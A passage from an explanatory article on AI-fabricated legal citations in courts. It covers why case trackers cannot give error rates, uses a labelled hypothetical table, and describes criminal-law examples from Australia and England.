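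As more tools search databases, misdescribed real cases may also be replacing invented ones, and they may be harder to notice. If judges catch fewer of these errors, the count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

There is no sign of a decline in Britain yet. Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but he writes that he was "proved wrong". His total was 76 on 3 September 2026 and grew by 24 in the next eight weeks. Britain accounts for few of the world's recorded cases, so its count can rise while Charlotin's falls.

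### Why the counts cannot give an error rate

The trackers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they record only some of the AI-assisted documents that contained a fabricated citation and don't record how many AI-assisted documents there were in total.

A fabricated citation enters a count only if someone notices it, a judge or tribunal writes about it, and the decision is published where a researcher can find it. If the defence's first revision had been accurate and Elliott had not discussed the matter in his judgment, *GR* would probably be in none of the databases. The UNSW researchers list early correction among the reasons their dataset is likely to be only "the tip of the iceberg". They add that AI errors can go undetected, and that a judge may not mention AI use that made no difference to the decision.

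The share of errors that reach publication also changes over time. Judges now know what to look for and may be more willing to write about what they find. The share could later fall if fake citations become so familiar that judges ignore them.

The number of AI-assisted documents is growing quickly, but nobody knows the total. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

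The best evidence about people without lawyers comes from American federal courts. Cohen-Sasson analysed about 2.8 million civil filings from the 2008 to 2025 financial years in *The New Pro Se* (2026). The share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. He then compared the writing style of complaints in two categories where self-representation rose especially sharply, excluding those on standard forms. After allowing for the share that his method would have flagged before generative AI, 13.9% of the later complaints looked AI-written. These figures do not establish that AI caused the rise, because a test of style can misclassify documents and other things changed over the same years. They do suggest that far more court documents contain AI text than any tracker lists.

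Invented numbers for three years show how misleading a count of cases can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents filed | 10,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Documents with a fabricated citation | 200 | 400 | 900 |
| Share of those that courts notice and publish | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Reported cases | 20 | 80 | 45 |

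Between the first and second years, reported cases quadruple although each document is half as likely to contain a fabrication, because filings and detection both increase. Between the second and third years, the error rate rises and more than twice as many false documents reach the courts, but reported cases fall by almost half because judges have stopped writing about most of them. A newspaper might mistake that fall for a sign that the problem was receding.

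Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. If self-represented Australians had filed 9,000 AI-assisted documents and lawyers 1,000, the 68 recorded cases involving litigants would be about 0.8% of their documents and the ten involving lawyers would be 1% of theirs, a slightly higher rate. If the document numbers were reversed, the litigants would have a far higher rate. Lee says his own percentages do not establish which group makes more errors, and neither do the other two counts.

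To get a usable rate of fabricated citations, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filed documents and repeat this each year. American federal filings are open enough for this, but in Australia the courts would have to cooperate, because outsiders often cannot see the documents.

### Criminal cases

Criminal cases make up a small part of the record. None of Lee's 100 entries is from the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. This is probably because people facing serious charges usually have lawyers, and because trials are mostly about what happened rather than case law. Lower criminal courts also seldom publish written reasons, so errors there may go unrecorded.

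Fictitious authorities had appeared in an Australian criminal matter before *GR*. In May 2023, before Castel had sanctioned anyone in *Mata*, Western Australia's Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by a Mr Nash, who represented himself. According to Charlotin's entry, Nash had cited non-existent authorities to argue that the court could transfer criminal proceedings to another state. The court thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

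In most criminal cases the accused did not write the document and cannot check it. GR was a seriously ill child who depended entirely on his lawyers. The remedies are also weaker than in civil litigation. In *JNE24* the lawyer could repay the money he had cost the other side, but a costs order cannot give back time spent in custody because of a mistaken ruling. An appeal may correct the ruling if someone discovers the error.

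According to The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute, a legal challenge in Tasmania revealed that a document justifying a parole condition cited "fictitious" case law, probably the product of AI hallucination. The challenge was brought by Sue Neill-Fraser, who served 13 years in prison for the murder of her partner, Bob Chappell, and left on parole in 2022. She has always said she is innocent. In 2024 the state's parole board prohibited her from telling the media, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent, and in 2025 it extended the condition to other public platforms. In September 2026, Justice Stephen Estcourt of the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the condition invalid. He held that it had denied her procedural fairness, was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty.

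When defence counsel cites a false case, the judge can test it before deciding anything. In Neill-Fraser's case, a public authority relied on the document in making its own decision, and no judge checked its citations first. The false material also worked against the person whose freedom was at stake, whereas in *GR* it supported an order the defence wanted. Neill-Fraser lived under the condition for roughly two years, while GR's verdict was about a day late.

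Responsibility is also less clear than for a barrister, who answers to the court and a regulator. The Point does not identify who wrote the parole document. Tasmania's Attorney-General, Guy Barnett, said the board was independent and he would write to its chair for an explanation. Some of Estcourt's grounds do not obviously depend on the fabricated cases, so the condition might have failed even if the cited cases had been real.

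*UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Recorder James Hay halted *Rex v FGD*, a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court in England, because he thought the defendant could no longer have a fair trial. The case involved no false citation. The complainant had used AI to prepare for court, and an examination of her phone found documents it had produced in response to her prompts. English law forbids coaching witnesses. Hay accepted that her main evidence was uncontaminated, because the police had recorded it soon after she reported the alleged offence, but the concern was how she might answer the defence's questions.

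The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. Lady Justice May reasoned that human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no complete record, so a court cannot find out what the coach suggested. The AI's suggestions were all on the phone, so the jury could read them, or an agreed summary, and take them into account. The judges thought the case was unlikely to be the only one of its kind and suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI.

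*FGD* differs from *GR* because the worry was that AI had influenced a witness's account of the facts. A jury has to judge such an account for itself, whereas a judge can look up a false citation. The user was a witness with no professional duty to verify legal sources, and she had not put an invented authority before the court. None of the three counts is designed to include such cases.

Police have also used AI to prepare evidence. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, reports that an English officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

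The closest parallel to *GR* involves a prosecutor rather than a defence lawyer. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report of 3 November 2026 that a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". As in *GR*, a professional advocate put an invented authority before a judge. But when the state makes that error, the false law may help to convict or detain someone, and that person's lawyers have to detect it.
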